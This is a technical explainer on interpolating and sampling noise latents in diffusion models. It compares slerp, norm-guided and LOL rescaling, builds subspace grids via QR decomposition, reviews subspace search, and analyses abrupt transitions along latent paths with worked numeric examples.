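The size of NAO's lead over slerp is puzzling because slerp already keeps the length almost constant. If both endpoints have a normal length, optimising length alone can improve little. The NAO paper's two-dimensional illustration shows slerp crossing improbable territory, but the lengths of random vectors vary widely in two dimensions and barely at all in 16,384. The lead would make more sense if the inverted endpoints were already defective.

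*NoiseDiffusion* (2024) also addresses slerp's poor results on real photographs. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to the interpolated latent, limits extreme values and puts back some information from the original pictures. The extra noise hides faults in the endpoints but makes the result resemble them less.

### The comparison on 1,250 pairs

Bodin and colleagues repeated Samuel and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, following its protocol closely. They inverted 50 photographs from each of 50 ImageNet classes and paired them within classes, which gave 1,250 pairs. Each method produced three intermediate images per pair.

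| Method | Class accuracy | FID (lower is better) | Time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.92% | 199 | 0.006 s |
| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 | 0.009 s |
| Norm-guided (NAO) | 62.1% | 46.0 | 30 s |
| LOL | 67.4% | 38.9 | 0.006 s |

Linear interpolation scores far below the other three methods. Those three are close to the ceiling, because the classifier recognises only 88.5 percent of real ImageNet test photographs. But the prompt named the class, which pushes every picture towards the right answer. The accuracy score therefore mainly measures whether a latent makes the model fail, and is a poor guide to whether a picture blends its two endpoints.

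LOL's lead over slerp is much less certain. Bodin and colleagues give no error bars. With 3,750 pictures per method, each score would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points if the pictures were independent, but the actual error is larger because pictures from the same pair resemble each other. The difference in speed along the path may also contribute to LOL's lead. If the three weights were evenly spaced, two of LOL's three points lay about 4 degrees nearer to a real photograph's latent than slerp's did, and that alone could make them easier to classify. NAO took about 5,000 times as long as LOL and came third in this test.

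That result contradicts Samuel and colleagues' finding, even though Bodin and colleagues used Samuel and colleagues' code. Bodin and colleagues offer two reasons, the first of which is the choice of FID features. Samuel and colleagues computed FID from 64 low-level features of the network, while the standard version uses 2,048 high-level features and tracks visual quality more closely. When Bodin and colleagues switched to the 64 features, NAO ranked first at 1.30, ahead of LOL at 1.72 and slerp at 2.28.

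The other suspected reason is poor inversion. Samuel and colleagues do not report how many inversion steps they used, but Bodin and colleagues, who used 400, suspect it was far fewer. To test this, Bodin and colleagues repeated the experiment on centroids, which average several latents instead of two, with a single inversion step. NAO's accuracy rose from 44.0 to 57.7 percent, closer to the 67.2 percent that Samuel and colleagues reported, and NAO again beat the other methods. But these centroids looked like superimposed photographs, as did the one-step midpoints described earlier.

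This explanation is plausible but incomplete. With a single step, the plain average of the latents scored 42.3 percent, but Samuel and colleagues reported 0 percent, so they almost certainly did not use exactly one step. Their latents were also less than half as large. Still, the experiment shows that defective endpoints can reverse the ranking of the methods.

### Centroids

A centroid is the equally weighted average of several latents. For K independent latents, the plain average has a length of about 192 / √K, which is 111 for three latents and 38 for 25. LOL multiplies the average by √K. Two simpler methods rescale each average individually, one to mean 0 and variance 1 and the other to a length of exactly 192.

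Bodin and colleagues formed 1,250 centroids from groups of 3, 5, 10 or 25 latents of the same class:

| Method | Class accuracy | FID | Time per centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.286% | 310 | 0.0004 s |
| Rescaled to mean 0, variance 1 | 44.6% | 88.8 | 0.001 s |
| Rescaled to length 192 | 44.6% | 88.4 | 0.001 s |
| Norm-guided (NAO) | 44.0% | 93.0 | 90 s |
| LOL | 46.3% | 87.7 | 0.0006 s |

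For centroids of more than two latents, any sensible rescaling gives most of the improvement, and which one is used hardly matters. But all the results are clearly worse than for pairs. Bodin and colleagues note that centroids of 10 or 25 latents often looked blurred or distorted with every method.

In theory this shouldn't happen, because the LOL centroid of 25 valid, independent latents has the same distribution as a fresh draw and should give an ordinary picture. A likely explanation is that inverted latents from one class share faults, such as a faint outline or a patch of weak noise in the same place. Averaging shrinks the independent parts of the latents but leaves the shared part intact, and rescaling then enlarges both. With 25 latents, a shared fault becomes five times as strong relative to the noise around it. LOL's error in length also grows with the number of latents. If every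 pair has a cosine of 0.05, LOL makes the result 2.5 percent too long for two latents and 48 percent too long for 25.

A centroid should not be expected to look like a typical member of its group. The cosine between a LOL centroid and each of its K independent latents is about 1 / √K, so with 25 latents the centroid is about 78 degrees from each of them, only slightly closer than an unrelated latent at about 90 degrees.

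### What a smooth sequence shows

If slerp between two fresh noise latents gives ten realistic pictures, each a little different from the last, then the seed-to-image map changes gradually along that arc, at least at the spacing tested. We learn little from the realism of the pictures in between, because every LOL point between two valid latents has the distribution of a fresh draw, and a model that makes good pictures from fresh noise should make good pictures there too.

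Resemblance to the endpoints is more informative. The midpoint lies 45 degrees from each endpoint, while an unrelated latent lies about 90 degrees away. A fair control is to generate pictures from unrelated latents with the same prompt and measure, with DreamSim for example, whether the midpoint picture is closer to the endpoint pictures than the unrelated pictures are. Without this control, a shared prompt can make any three photographs of dogs look like a progression. The angle between the two endpoints does not indicate how similar their pictures are, because it is close to 90 degrees for almost every pair.

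White notes that researchers often use interpolation to argue that a generator has not simply memorised its training pictures. *Latent Iterative Refinement Flow* (2025) reports signs of memorisation in a flow-matching model trained on a small set of face photographs. The picture stayed nearly the same along part of the line and then jumped to another. Many different noise latents also led to almost identical faces, which suggests that generation was collapsing towards the training pictures. The test used linear interpolation, but the short midpoints probably did not cause the jump, since two other training methods gave more gradual changes on the same test. Smooth changes along a line are weaker evidence against memorisation, because the line covers only a small part of the space and the model may still have memorised pictures elsewhere.

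A smooth sequence also doesn't show that the model arranges pictures along that path, because the experimenter chose the rule that produced it. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, illustrate this by connecting two points in data shaped like a letter C. The straight line cuts across the gap, and slerp also leaves the curve. A path chosen to favour dense regions bends toward the most crowded part of the data. Their own method uses the denoiser's derivatives to compute a curved path that runs parallel to the C. A dog that changes colour before posture along one kind of path may therefore change in a different order along another.

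LOL and slerp move along the same arc at different rates. With ten equal steps in w, LOL turns 6.3 degrees in the first step and 11.3 degrees in the step that reaches the midpoint, while slerp turns 9 degrees in every step. A change that looks sudden in the middle of a LOL sequence may therefore look gradual with slerp. Plotting the amount of change against the angle instead of w removes this difference.

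## Building a low-dimensional subspace and sampling a grid in it

Interpolating between two noise latents produces pictures along an arc. With three or more latents, a researcher can lay a grid over part of the subspace they span and generate a picture at every grid point. Bodin and colleagues give a procedure for this that does not depend on the denoiser's design. The grids are easy to make but easy to misread, because they show only a very small part of what the model can produce.

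### The procedure

The subspace is built from K noise latents, either sampled at random or obtained by inverting existing images. Papers often call these seed latents, but "example latents" avoids confusion with random seeds.

1. Write the K latents as the columns of a matrix X, which has D rows, one for each number in a latent.
2. Split X into U · R by QR decomposition. The columns of U are K perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same subspace. R is a K-by-K triangular table of how much of each direction goes into each latent.
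3. Choose K coordinates h and compute the point y = U · h.
4. Find the weights w that build the same point from the original latents, so that y = X · w. Bodin and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse of X for this, which here amounts to solving R · w = h.
5. Divide y by √(w₁² + … + w_K²), which is the LOL rescaling for noise with mean zero.
6. Run the deterministic sampler from the result, with the same prompt and settings at every grid point.

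Here is the calculation for three latents of four numbers each:

x₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)

x₂ = (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5)

x₃ = (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5)

QR decomposition gives these directions:

u₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

u₂ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5)

u₃ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)

In terms of these, x₁ = 2u₁, x₂ = u₁ + 2u₂ and x₃ = u₂ + 2u₃.

Suppose the chosen coordinates are (2, 2, 2), which give y = (3, 1, 1, −1). Only x₃ contains u₃, so x₃ must have a weight of 1. At that weight, x₃ also supplies one of the two units of u₂, and x₂ supplies the other with a weight of 0.5. The remaining 1.5 units of u₁ require a weight of 0.75 on x₁. The squared weights add up to 1.8125. Dividing y by the square root of that sum, 1.346, gives the final latent, (2.23, 0.74, 0.74, −0.74).

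In the Stable Diffusion 3 setup that Bodin and colleagues use, real latents are simpler in that any two fresh draws are almost perpendicular. Each latent has 147,456 numbers and a length of about 384, so the diagonal entries of R are close to 384 in size and the others are around 1. The weights are therefore almost exactly h / 384. The procedure takes a direction from the coordinates and places the latent about 384 units from the origin in that direction.

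### K latents give a (K − 1)-dimensional family

Doubling the coordinates in the example to (4, 4, 4) doubles y, the weights and the divisor, so the final latent does not change. The same holds for any positive number c:

U · (c·h) / ‖c·w‖ = U · h / ‖w‖

All points on a ray from the origin therefore give the same picture. A negative c reverses all the latent's signs, which generally gives a different picture. At the origin, the formula is undefined (0 / 0). Because only the direction of h matters, two latents yield a circle of pictures, three yield the surface of a sphere, and K yield a (K − 1)-dimensional family.

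A careless grid can therefore contain many repeats. With two example latents, the grid points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) all give the same picture. Repeats can also occur with five latents. QR decomposition puts x₁ on the first axis, so its coordinates are about (384, 0, 0, 0, 0). A grid centred there that varies the first two coordinates leaves the other three at zero, so its pictures form only a one-dimensional family. If it varies the second and third coordinates instead, every picture comes from a different latent. Bodin and colleagues label the axes of their five-dimensional grids only 1 to 4, which would make sense if they number from zero and leave out the axis through x₁.

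Equal steps on such a grid turn the latent by unequal angles, as they do along a LOL line. Moving from the centre to 96 along the second axis turns the latent by 14 degrees, but moving from 288 to 384 turns it by only 8, so pictures may change more slowly near the edge.

Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, remove the redundancy with a method they call O³. It allows only non-negative weights whose squares sum to 1, and it describes them with K − 1 coordinates between 0 and 1. For three example latents and coordinates p and q, their formula reduces to

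w₁ = p

w₂ = √(1 − p²) · sin(90° · q)

w₃ = √(1 − p²) · cos(90° · q)

At p = q = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.61 and 0.61. Equal areas of the coordinate square correspond to equal areas of the sphere, so the points of a uniform grid do not crowd into one region. The whole edge at p = 1 maps to the single latent x₁, so a row of identical pictures there comes from the coordinates, not the model. Excluding negative weights leaves out most of the subspace. With three latents, O³ covers one eighth of the sphere, and each further latent halves that share.

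### How much of the noise space a grid reaches

Projecting a fresh noise latent onto each of the K perpendicular directions gives a number with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of these K numbers add up to K on average, while the squared length of the whole latent averages D. The subspace therefore contains, on average, a fraction K/D of a fresh latent's squared length.

In Stable Diffusion 3, a subspace built from five latents captures about 5 / 147,456, or 0.003 percent, of the squared length of a fresh latent. The closest direction in the subspace is typically about 89.7 degrees from the fresh latent. Capturing a tenth of the squared length would take about 14,750 example latents. *Search at the Cost of Sampling* (Fan, Doumont and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where 100 latents of 16,384 numbers capture about 0.6 percent of the squared length of a random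 direction.

This fraction measures the noise rather than the pictures, and some parts of the noise affect the picture much more than others. *Colorful-Noise* (2026) reports that the low-frequency part, which varies slowly across the frame, mainly determines global structure and colour, while the high-frequency part controls finer details. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) goes further and treats the visual effect of the high frequencies as negligible. Halving the resolution of a latent three times keeps only the low-frequency part and leaves 1/64 of the numbers, or 2,304 for Stable Diffusion 3. Five examples would still capture only about 0.2 percent of the squared length of that part.

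Willis and colleagues drew 100 noise latents for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and kept the two, four or six whose pictures scored highest on ImageReward, a network that rates how well a picture fits its prompt. They then generated 100 pictures on a grid over the subspace and measured their diversity as one minus the average CLIP similarity between pictures. The table gives medians over 30 repetitions, with the ImageReward score first and the diversity second.

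| 100 pictures from | "A green colored rabbit." | "Two roses in a vase." | "Two dogs in the park." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | −0.16 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.36 / 0.16 |
| Best half of 200 fresh draws | 1.01 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.09 | 0.73 / 0.15 |
| Grid, 2 examples | 1.67 / 0.06 | 1.43 / 0.05 | 0.83 / 0.09 |
| Grid, 4 examples | 1.55 / 0.08 | 1.29 / 0.08 | 0.74 / 0.13 |
| Grid, 6 examples | 1.56 / 0.09 | 1.34 / 0.09 | 0.68 / 0.13 |

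As expected, the grids are less varied than ordinary samples, but they retain far more than 0.003 percent of that variety. Part of the loss may come from choosing high-scoring examples, which are likely to resemble each other. Keeping the best half of 200 draws did not make the rabbits less varied, but picking the best six of 100 is a much stricter selection. Grids built from randomly chosen latents would separate the effect of selection from the effect of restricting samples to a subspace.

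The high scores show that grid pictures inherit properties from the examples. With non-negative weights, every point in a two-example grid is within about 45 degrees of one of its examples. This limit rises to 66 degrees for six examples and 84 degrees for 90, so pictures from larger subspaces should inherit less. In a separate test on FLUX, Willis and colleagues found that pairs of pictures had more similar scores when the angle between their latents was smaller, and that this relationship was smooth even at large angles.

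### Cars, chairs and simulated drag

Bodin and colleagues built one subspace from the latents of five sports-car pictures and another from the latents of five rocking-chair pictures. In each subspace, they varied two coordinates at a time around x₁. With Stable Diffusion 3, the grid points produced varied, high-quality pictures of cars and chairs. The same prompts and procedure worked with Stable Diffusion 2.1, although the pictures looked worse. The grids are illustrations, and the paper does not count failed pictures or measure variety.

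They also generated the car grids without the LOL rescaling. Stable Diffusion 2.1 then produced no cars at all, and both models produced pictures that looked the same at every coordinate. This is probably because the coordinates were much smaller than those of a full-length latent. Their scale makes no difference with LOL, but without the rescaling, small coordinates put all the points close to the all-zero latent and to each other. A grid centred exactly at the full-length latent x₁ should have produced at least one good car, because the weights there are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and rescaling changes nothing.

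The same procedure also works on models that do not generate images. Bodin and colleagues took three latents from SLIDE, a diffusion model that generates three-dimensional shapes, and produced a 10-by-10 grid of designs. They then used OpenVSP, a program for early aircraft design, to compute the wave drag (air resistance caused by shock waves at high speed) for a 100-by-100 grid over the same region. This gave them a map of drag over the subspace. A standard optimiser could search the subspace for a good design, but they did not run such a search, and their simulation was simple.

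Willis and colleagues made a similar map for pictures. They asked FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, for two astronauts playing badminton on the moon while drinking tea. Three samples did not match the prompt and had ImageReward scores of 1.31, 1.61 and 1.64. They then scored a 256-by-256 grid of pictures in the subspace of those three samples, and the best scored 1.96. The grid contains 65,536 pictures, so it is not surprising that at least one scored higher than the three samples. A fair test would compare the best picture in the grid with the best of 65,536 fresh samples.

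### Reading a grid

If every car in a sports-car grid stands alone in the middle of the frame against a plain background, the prompt is enough to explain it. The prompt describes a parked, coloured sports car that is entirely visible in the centre, with natural lighting and a simple background, and it specifies a camera. The grid can't show whether the noise latents would have varied any of these features under a less specific prompt. Removing one phrase from the prompt while keeping the latents and coordinates the same would test this.

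Other features stay constant because of the examples. If all five cars happen to face left, most of the grid may face left too, especially near the examples. The prompt doesn't specify a direction, and the model may produce right-facing cars just as often from other latents. If the original examples were responsible, the direction should change when five new examples are used with the same prompt.

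Some features never appear because the model rarely or never produces them for that prompt. A feature's absence from even many grids is weak evidence of this, because neighbouring pictures in a grid are not independent. Pictures made from fresh noise latents are better evidence. If none of 300 independent pictures has the feature, the model probably produces it less than 1 percent of the time for that prompt. It might still produce the feature with a different prompt.

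The axes, like the constants, need cautious interpretation, because QR decomposition builds them in the order of the latents. Listing x₃ first gives different axes for the same subspace. In another order, a change from red to blue cars along a row might run diagonally or mix with a change of viewpoint, so such a row does not show that the model has a colour axis. Unlike methods that compute directions from the model's derivatives, this procedure does not choose axes by their effect on the picture.

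### Controls

The simplest control is to repeat the grid with new random draws. In Willis and colleagues' two-example grids for the roses, the average score ranged from 0.70 to 1.77 across the middle 90 percent of repetitions, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 for ordinary samples. One impressive grid could therefore be luck, so it makes sense to report the spread over perhaps 20 subspaces.

If the examples were chosen for a property, such as a high score or a particular car shape, it helps to repeat the test with new examples that share the property. If the effect persists, it doesn't depend on the particular pictures. It also helps to test random subspaces built from unselected examples, with the same prompt and the same number of latents and coordinates. A trend that also appears there isn't due to the property. All the grids should cover the same angles, because wider grids look more varied.

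The baseline is fresh latents drawn outside any subspace. Since LOL points between random examples are distributed like fresh draws, a random subspace should give less varied pictures but not better ones on average. Consistent with this, Willis and colleagues found that random sampling in a subspace of Boltz-2, a model that predicts protein structures, did not beat taking the best of the same number of ordinary samples.

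Inverted examples need the checks described earlier because rescaling can amplify a fault they share, as it can with centroids. In O³, a shared fault can become up to √K times as strong, or about 9.5 times for 90 latents. In grids that allow negative weights, the fault can cancel out instead. If a grid gets worse towards its centre but not towards its corners, an amplified shared fault may be the cause.

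### Searching a subspace

Much of the recent work uses these subspaces for search rather than display. The usual method is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to choose the next point to try.

Willis and colleagues designed a task in which Stable Diffusion 2.1 received only the prompt "A vehicle", but the score depended on a hidden prompt that named an attribute, a vehicle type and a setting. They searched subspaces built from 3, 9 and 90 examples, with 100 attempts for the two smaller sizes and 1,000 for the largest. Optimisation with LOL or O³ found substantially better pictures than taking the best of ordinary samples, but optimisation without rescaling did not. O³ and LOL performed equally well in the two smaller subspaces, and O³ was clearly better with 90 examples.

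Some runs used examples inverted from pictures that already matched one part of the hidden prompt. This helped at every subspace size, but less as the number of examples grew, which fits the weaker inheritance in larger subspaces. The smallest subspaces contained few good pictures, so random search did nearly as well as Bayesian optimisation. The best size also depends on the number of evaluations. In the Boltz-2 experiments, three examples worked best with 20 evaluations and seven worked best with 500.

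Fan and colleagues search the whole sphere of noise latents instead of fixing a subspace. They started with 100 latents for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used a linear model of the score to choose each new one. Of the two selection rules they compared, expected improvement put nearly all of each new latent's squared length in the span of the latents already tried, while Thompson sampling put only about 1 percent there. Both beat ordinary sampling, and expected improvement did much better than Thompson sampling. For these prompts, mixing known latents therefore worked better than mostly exploring new directions, even though the known latents spanned only a tiny part of the space.

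Staying in that span can also limit a search. In *SABLE*, Bodin, Kreusser and colleagues (2026) split each new latent into a part inside the span of earlier latents and a part outside it, and set the size of the outside part in advance. They tested the method on scientific models with 3,000 evaluations per run. On a model of particle-detector signals whose latents each contain 6,480 numbers, SABLE reached a best score of 0.86. An existing optimiser, TuRBO, scored 0.83 in the full space, but only 0.54 and 0.57 in fixed subspaces built from 90 and 300 examples.

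Fixed subspaces sometimes did as well as the full space or better. For a turbulence model, TuRBO scored 0.94 in both subspaces and 0.93 in the full space. For a model that designs peptides, it scored 0.97 and 0.95 in the subspaces and 0.68 in the full space, probably because the smaller spaces were easier to search. What a small subspace misses therefore depends on the score being optimized as well as on K/D. These experiments did not include an image model.

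Other researchers search small spaces inside the denoiser. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) vary a few parameters that warp the denoiser's attention features. A user repeatedly picks the pictures closest to one they have in mind, and the optimiser uses these choices to propose the next set. The K/D rule does not apply because the noise stays fixed.

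The noise latent has an advantage over such spaces because its correct distribution is known. In *Latent Diffusion*, an artists' tool for Stable Diffusion, Zhong and Huang (2025) combine and extrapolate vectors inside the network. When they moved too far from meaningful vectors, they reached what they call "latent deserts", where the pictures resembled drawings on parchment or inscriptions carved in stone. LOL prevents the corresponding failure in noise space, but vectors inside the network have no equally simple target distribution.

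## Locating abrupt changes along a path

Most pictures along an arc between two noise latents resemble their neighbours, but occasionally one differs sharply from the one before it. The researcher may have spaced the samples too widely, or the seed-to-image map may be very steep at that point. Generating more pictures between those two shows which explanation is correct.

### Step sizes and bisection

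Place K + 1 noise latents at equal angles along the arc, generate a picture from each with the same prompt and sampler, and measure the distance Δₖ between picture k and picture k + 1. Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, summarise such a path with four numbers:

- path length L, the sum of all the Δₖ
- endpoint distance D, measured directly from the first picture to the last
- tortuosity, L / D
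- the largest single step

Distances between finished image latents can show where a path changes abruptly. A perceptual distance such as DreamSim can be used in the same way and more closely matches what a viewer would notice.

Suppose ten steps of 9 degrees give DreamSim distances of 0.06, 0.05, 0.07, 0.06, 0.41, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.06. The path length is 0.94, and if the first and last pictures differ by 0.50, the tortuosity is 1.9. The distance for the fifth step, from 36 to 45 degrees, is about seven times the median.

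To bisect that interval, generate a picture at 40.5 degrees, compare it with the pictures at 36 and 45, keep the half with the larger change, and repeat. The results might look like this:

| Width of interval | Change across it | Change per degree |
|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 4.5° | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 2.25° | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 1.13° | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.56° | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 0.28° | 0.31 | 1.1 |
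| 0.14° | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| 0.07° | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The change hardly shrinks as the interval is halved down to 0.56 degrees, which is what a discontinuity in the map would produce. From 0.28 degrees down, halving the interval also halves the change, so the map is continuous and the transition is about 0.3 degrees wide. This search took seven extra images, whereas sampling the whole 90-degree arc at the finest spacing would take about 1,280.

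Bisection follows only one jump. If the pictures change from a mountain to a lion and back between two neighbouring samples, the original ten steps miss both changes, so adding some randomly placed points helps. Generating a picture twice from the same latent also helps, because any difference between the two copies is numerical error, and bisection can't resolve changes smaller than that.

### A plane with mountains and lions in it

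Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, looked for boundaries across a plane instead of along a line. They drew three random noise latents for DreamShaper 8, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and combined them as

z = z₀ + α · (z₁ − z₀) + β · (z₂ − z₀)

with α and β between 0 and 1. They normalised each result to avoid the short latents that plain averaging produces. For each of three such triplets, they generated 60,000 pictures with 50 DDIM steps and a guidance strength of 5. The prompt was "High quality picture, 4k, detailed", which names no subject, so the noise latent decided whether the picture showed a mountain or a lion. A prompt that asks for a mountain would leave much less room for a jump of this kind.

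They described the plane with a Fisher metric, which measures how easily one could distinguish the outputs of two nearby parameter settings. At each point it assigns a small move (dα, dβ) the length ds, where

ds² = g₁₁ · dα² + 2g₁₂ · dα · dβ + g₂₂ · dβ²

If g₁₁ = 4, g₂₂ = 100 and g₁₂ = 0, a move of 0.01 in α has length 0.02, and the same move in β has length 0.1. The shortest path between two points, called a geodesic, tends to pass through regions where a given change in α or β has a small length.

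A Fisher metric requires a distribution of outputs at each setting, but a deterministic sampler gives only one picture per latent. Lobashev and colleagues therefore assumed that the CLIP vectors for each setting scatter around a mean with variance 1 in every direction. The statistical difference between two settings is then half the squared distance between their CLIP vectors. They trained a small network to represent log Z, a function of α and β that reproduces these differences, and used the function's second derivatives as the metric.

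Within a region of similar pictures, the geodesics were almost straight, but they bent at the boundaries. Averaged over many paths, they were barely shorter than straight lines. Their mean length in CLIP space was 72.3 ± 4.0, against 73.6 ± 3.5 for straight lines. Measured by a perceptual distance, the means were 3.12 ± 0.16 and 3.17 ± 0.23. These differences are well within the stated spread, so they don't show that the curved paths were smoother in general.

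When Lobashev and colleagues repeatedly magnified the boundary between mountains and lions, the two kinds of picture continued to intermingle, even where neighbouring points differed by only 10⁻⁵ in α or β. They describe the boundary as fractal, meaning that it shows similar patterns at every magnification, and compare it to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

A second version of the experiment replaced CLIP distances with a network trained to recover α and β from the picture. That network could locate every picture exactly, and log Z came out smooth. The results differ because the trained network picks up any difference between two pictures, and under a deterministic sampler two pictures nearly always differ. CLIP distances measure how much the content differs, which is a lot for a mountain and a lion. The boundary is therefore a sharp change in what CLIP represents, and its exact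 height depends on CLIP's scale.

Lobashev and colleagues also report that the boundaries stayed in place with every feature extractor they tried, so the boundaries are probably not artifacts of CLIP. But their most rigorous test of the method did not cover the CLIP version. They used the trained network and many random samples per setting on two physics models with known solutions, and reconstructed the free energy (the physical counterpart of log Z) and its first derivatives with smaller errors than two existing methods. The log Z network adds some uncertainty because it uses ReLU units, which make it piecewise linear. Its exact second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, so any estimate of the metric depends on the distance over which one measures the change in slope.

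### Very steep or infinitely steep

Lobashev and colleagues argue that the model has a "divergent Lipschitz constant" at the boundaries. A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so a divergent one would mean that the model's sensitivity to its input has no finite limit there.

This can't be literally true of the model they used. Its denoiser consists of additions, multiplications, smooth activation functions and normalisations that include a small constant to prevent division by zero. In exact arithmetic, such a function is continuous, and its slope has an upper limit on any bounded set of inputs. Fifty DDIM steps chain fifty such functions together, so the slope of the whole chain is at most the product of their limits, which is finite.

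The product of the enlargement factors across all steps can still be very large. If every step enlarges a small difference by a factor of 1.3, fifty steps enlarge it by about 500,000, and a difference of one part in a million becomes plainly visible. Continuity also guarantees that every line from a mountain to a lion contains intermediate pictures, even if the interval containing them is very narrow.

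The mathematical example in the paper is consistent with this. It uses one-dimensional data with two equally likely clusters at −1 and +1, each with standard deviation σ. Halfway between the clusters, the rate at which the ODE separates neighbouring points at the end of generation is

λ = (β / 2) · (1 + (1 − σ²) / σ⁴)

where β is now the rate at which the forward process adds noise. For σ = 0.5 this gives 6.5β, and for σ = 0.1 about 4,950β. It becomes infinite only at σ = 0, when each cluster shrinks to a single point. The divergence belongs to that idealised limit, and a trained network only approximates it.

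Rounding may explain part of the fractal pattern. Lobashev and colleagues report self-similar patterns from a scale of 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁸, which they give as the accuracy of float16, a 16-bit number format. That accuracy holds only near zero. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring float16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart. Changing α by 10⁻⁵ shifts a typical number in the latent by about the same amount, so after rounding, most of the larger numbers would stay the same while a few would jump by 0.0005. If the denoiser received latents in this format, neighbouring points in the magnified pictures differed mainly by scattered rounding errors, which could make a smooth boundary look speckled.

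Repeating the magnification with 64-bit numbers would separate the effects of rounding from those of the map itself. Applying a nonlinear map fifty times can produce an intricate boundary without rounding error, but only over a limited range of scales. Bisection at the higher precision should therefore eventually reach an interval where halving the width also halves the change across it.

### Whether contradictory prompts make paths rougher

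The boundary in that plane appeared under a single, vague prompt. Liang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 to compare ordinary prompts with prompts that contain a contradiction, such as a chicken with teeth, a fish walking on legs or a penguin flying. For each pair of random noise latents, they followed the same slerp arc in 20 steps under both kinds of prompt, so only the prompt differed.

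| | Ordinary prompts | Contradictory prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 5.37 | 6.24 |
| Mean step | 0.259 | 0.304 |
| 95th-percentile step | 0.453 | 0.496 |
| Largest step | 0.530 | 0.568 |

Contradictory prompts gave paths about 18 percent longer than ordinary prompts did, but the distance between endpoints was only about 4 percent greater, so tortuosity was 15 percent higher. Dividing the average path length by the average endpoint distance gives roughly 5.7 for ordinary prompts and 6.6 for contradictory ones, so even the ordinary paths are far from straight. These figures can only be compared between paths with the same number of steps, because sampling a winding path more finely increases its measured length.

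In Liang and colleagues' measurements, pictures changed somewhat faster along the whole arc under contradictory prompts than under ordinary ones, with no sign that the change was concentrated in a few places. This is weaker than their conclusion that contradictory prompts cause abrupt, "heavy-tailed" jumps. The largest step was bigger under the contradictory prompt in only 57 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50. Relative to the mean step it was smaller, at 1.9 times the mean compared with 2.0 for ordinary prompts. These ratios are also a useful baseline for other paths. A largest step of twice the mean is normal, so the sevenfold step in the bisection example is unusually large.

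The cause of the faster change is also uncertain. A change of setting or style could alter the step sizes by itself, and the published examples include such changes, although Liang and colleagues say that paired prompts differ only in the contradiction. The ordinary fish swims in a river, while the contradictory one walks in a desert. The ordinary chicken prompt specifies a photorealistic portrait on a farm, while the prompt for a chicken with teeth specifies a scientific illustration.

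The paper's title refers to a different measurement. Liang and colleagues estimated the local complexity around each noise latent, meaning how quickly the most sensitive direction rotates as the latent moves. They also measured how much fine detail appears in the change that this direction produces. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rank correlation between the two was 0.41 for ordinary prompts and 0.08 for contradictory ones. In FLUX.1, it was 40 percent lower for contradictory prompts. They interpret this to mean that the model normally bends its map to encode detail, but bends it without encoding more detail when the prompt is contradictory.

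A weaker correlation doesn't establish that the bending is wasted, and one test in the same study counts against the idea that contradictions cause extreme bending. A random contradictory picture had higher local complexity than a random ordinary one only 43 percent of the time. Dividing local complexity by the amount of fine detail raised this to 82 percent, so the relation between the two quantities does help distinguish contradictory pictures from ordinary ones. The model sometimes left out the contradiction in a prompt, such as water flowing upwards, and produced an ordinary picture. The geometry stayed stable in those cases, so the measure depends on what the model draws, not on the wording of the prompt.

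### Where the nearest picture changes

In *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026) try to explain why a continuous process can appear to jump by studying the shape of the data support, the set of all pictures that the data distribution can produce. Most noisy states have a single nearest point on this set, and at low noise the denoiser moves them roughly towards it. The states with two or more equally near points form the projection caustic, and a small move across it changes which picture is nearest.

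The simplest case has a support of only two points, −1 and +1, which are equally likely. The caustic is the single value x = 0. If a noisy state x is one of these points plus noise of standard deviation σ, the probability that it came from +1 is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x / σ²))

and the best predicted clean value is the average w · (+1) + (1 − w) · (−1). For a state slightly to the right of the caustic, at x = 0.1, this gives:

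| Noise σ | Probability of +1 | Predicted clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.99 |

At x = −0.1 the predictions have the same sizes as at x = 0.1 but the opposite sign. The denoiser's predictions for the two states are nearly the same at high noise and close to opposite ends at low noise. The prediction is continuous in x at every noise level above zero, but the band where both possibilities have substantial probability narrows as the noise falls. The probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between x = −1.1σ² and x = 1.1σ², a range of about ±0.27 at σ = 0.5 and ±0.04 at σ = 0.2.

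The balance point also depends on how common each kind of picture is. If +1 is three times as likely as −1, the balance point moves to x = −0.55σ², which is −0.14 at σ = 0.5 and −0.02 at σ = 0.2. This shift shrinks to zero as the noise disappears, so the balance point's final position depends only on the geometry.

The same example, with the two points replaced by narrow clusters of standard deviation 0.2, shows how steep the full map from starting noise to output can be. In one dimension the paths of the ODE can't cross, so each starting value keeps its percentile as it moves from the noise distribution to the data distribution. Starting values of −0.001 and +0.001 therefore end at −0.37 and +0.37, and the slope at exactly zero is 0.2 · exp(12.5), or about 54,000. With two exact points instead of clusters, the map would be discontinuous at zero.

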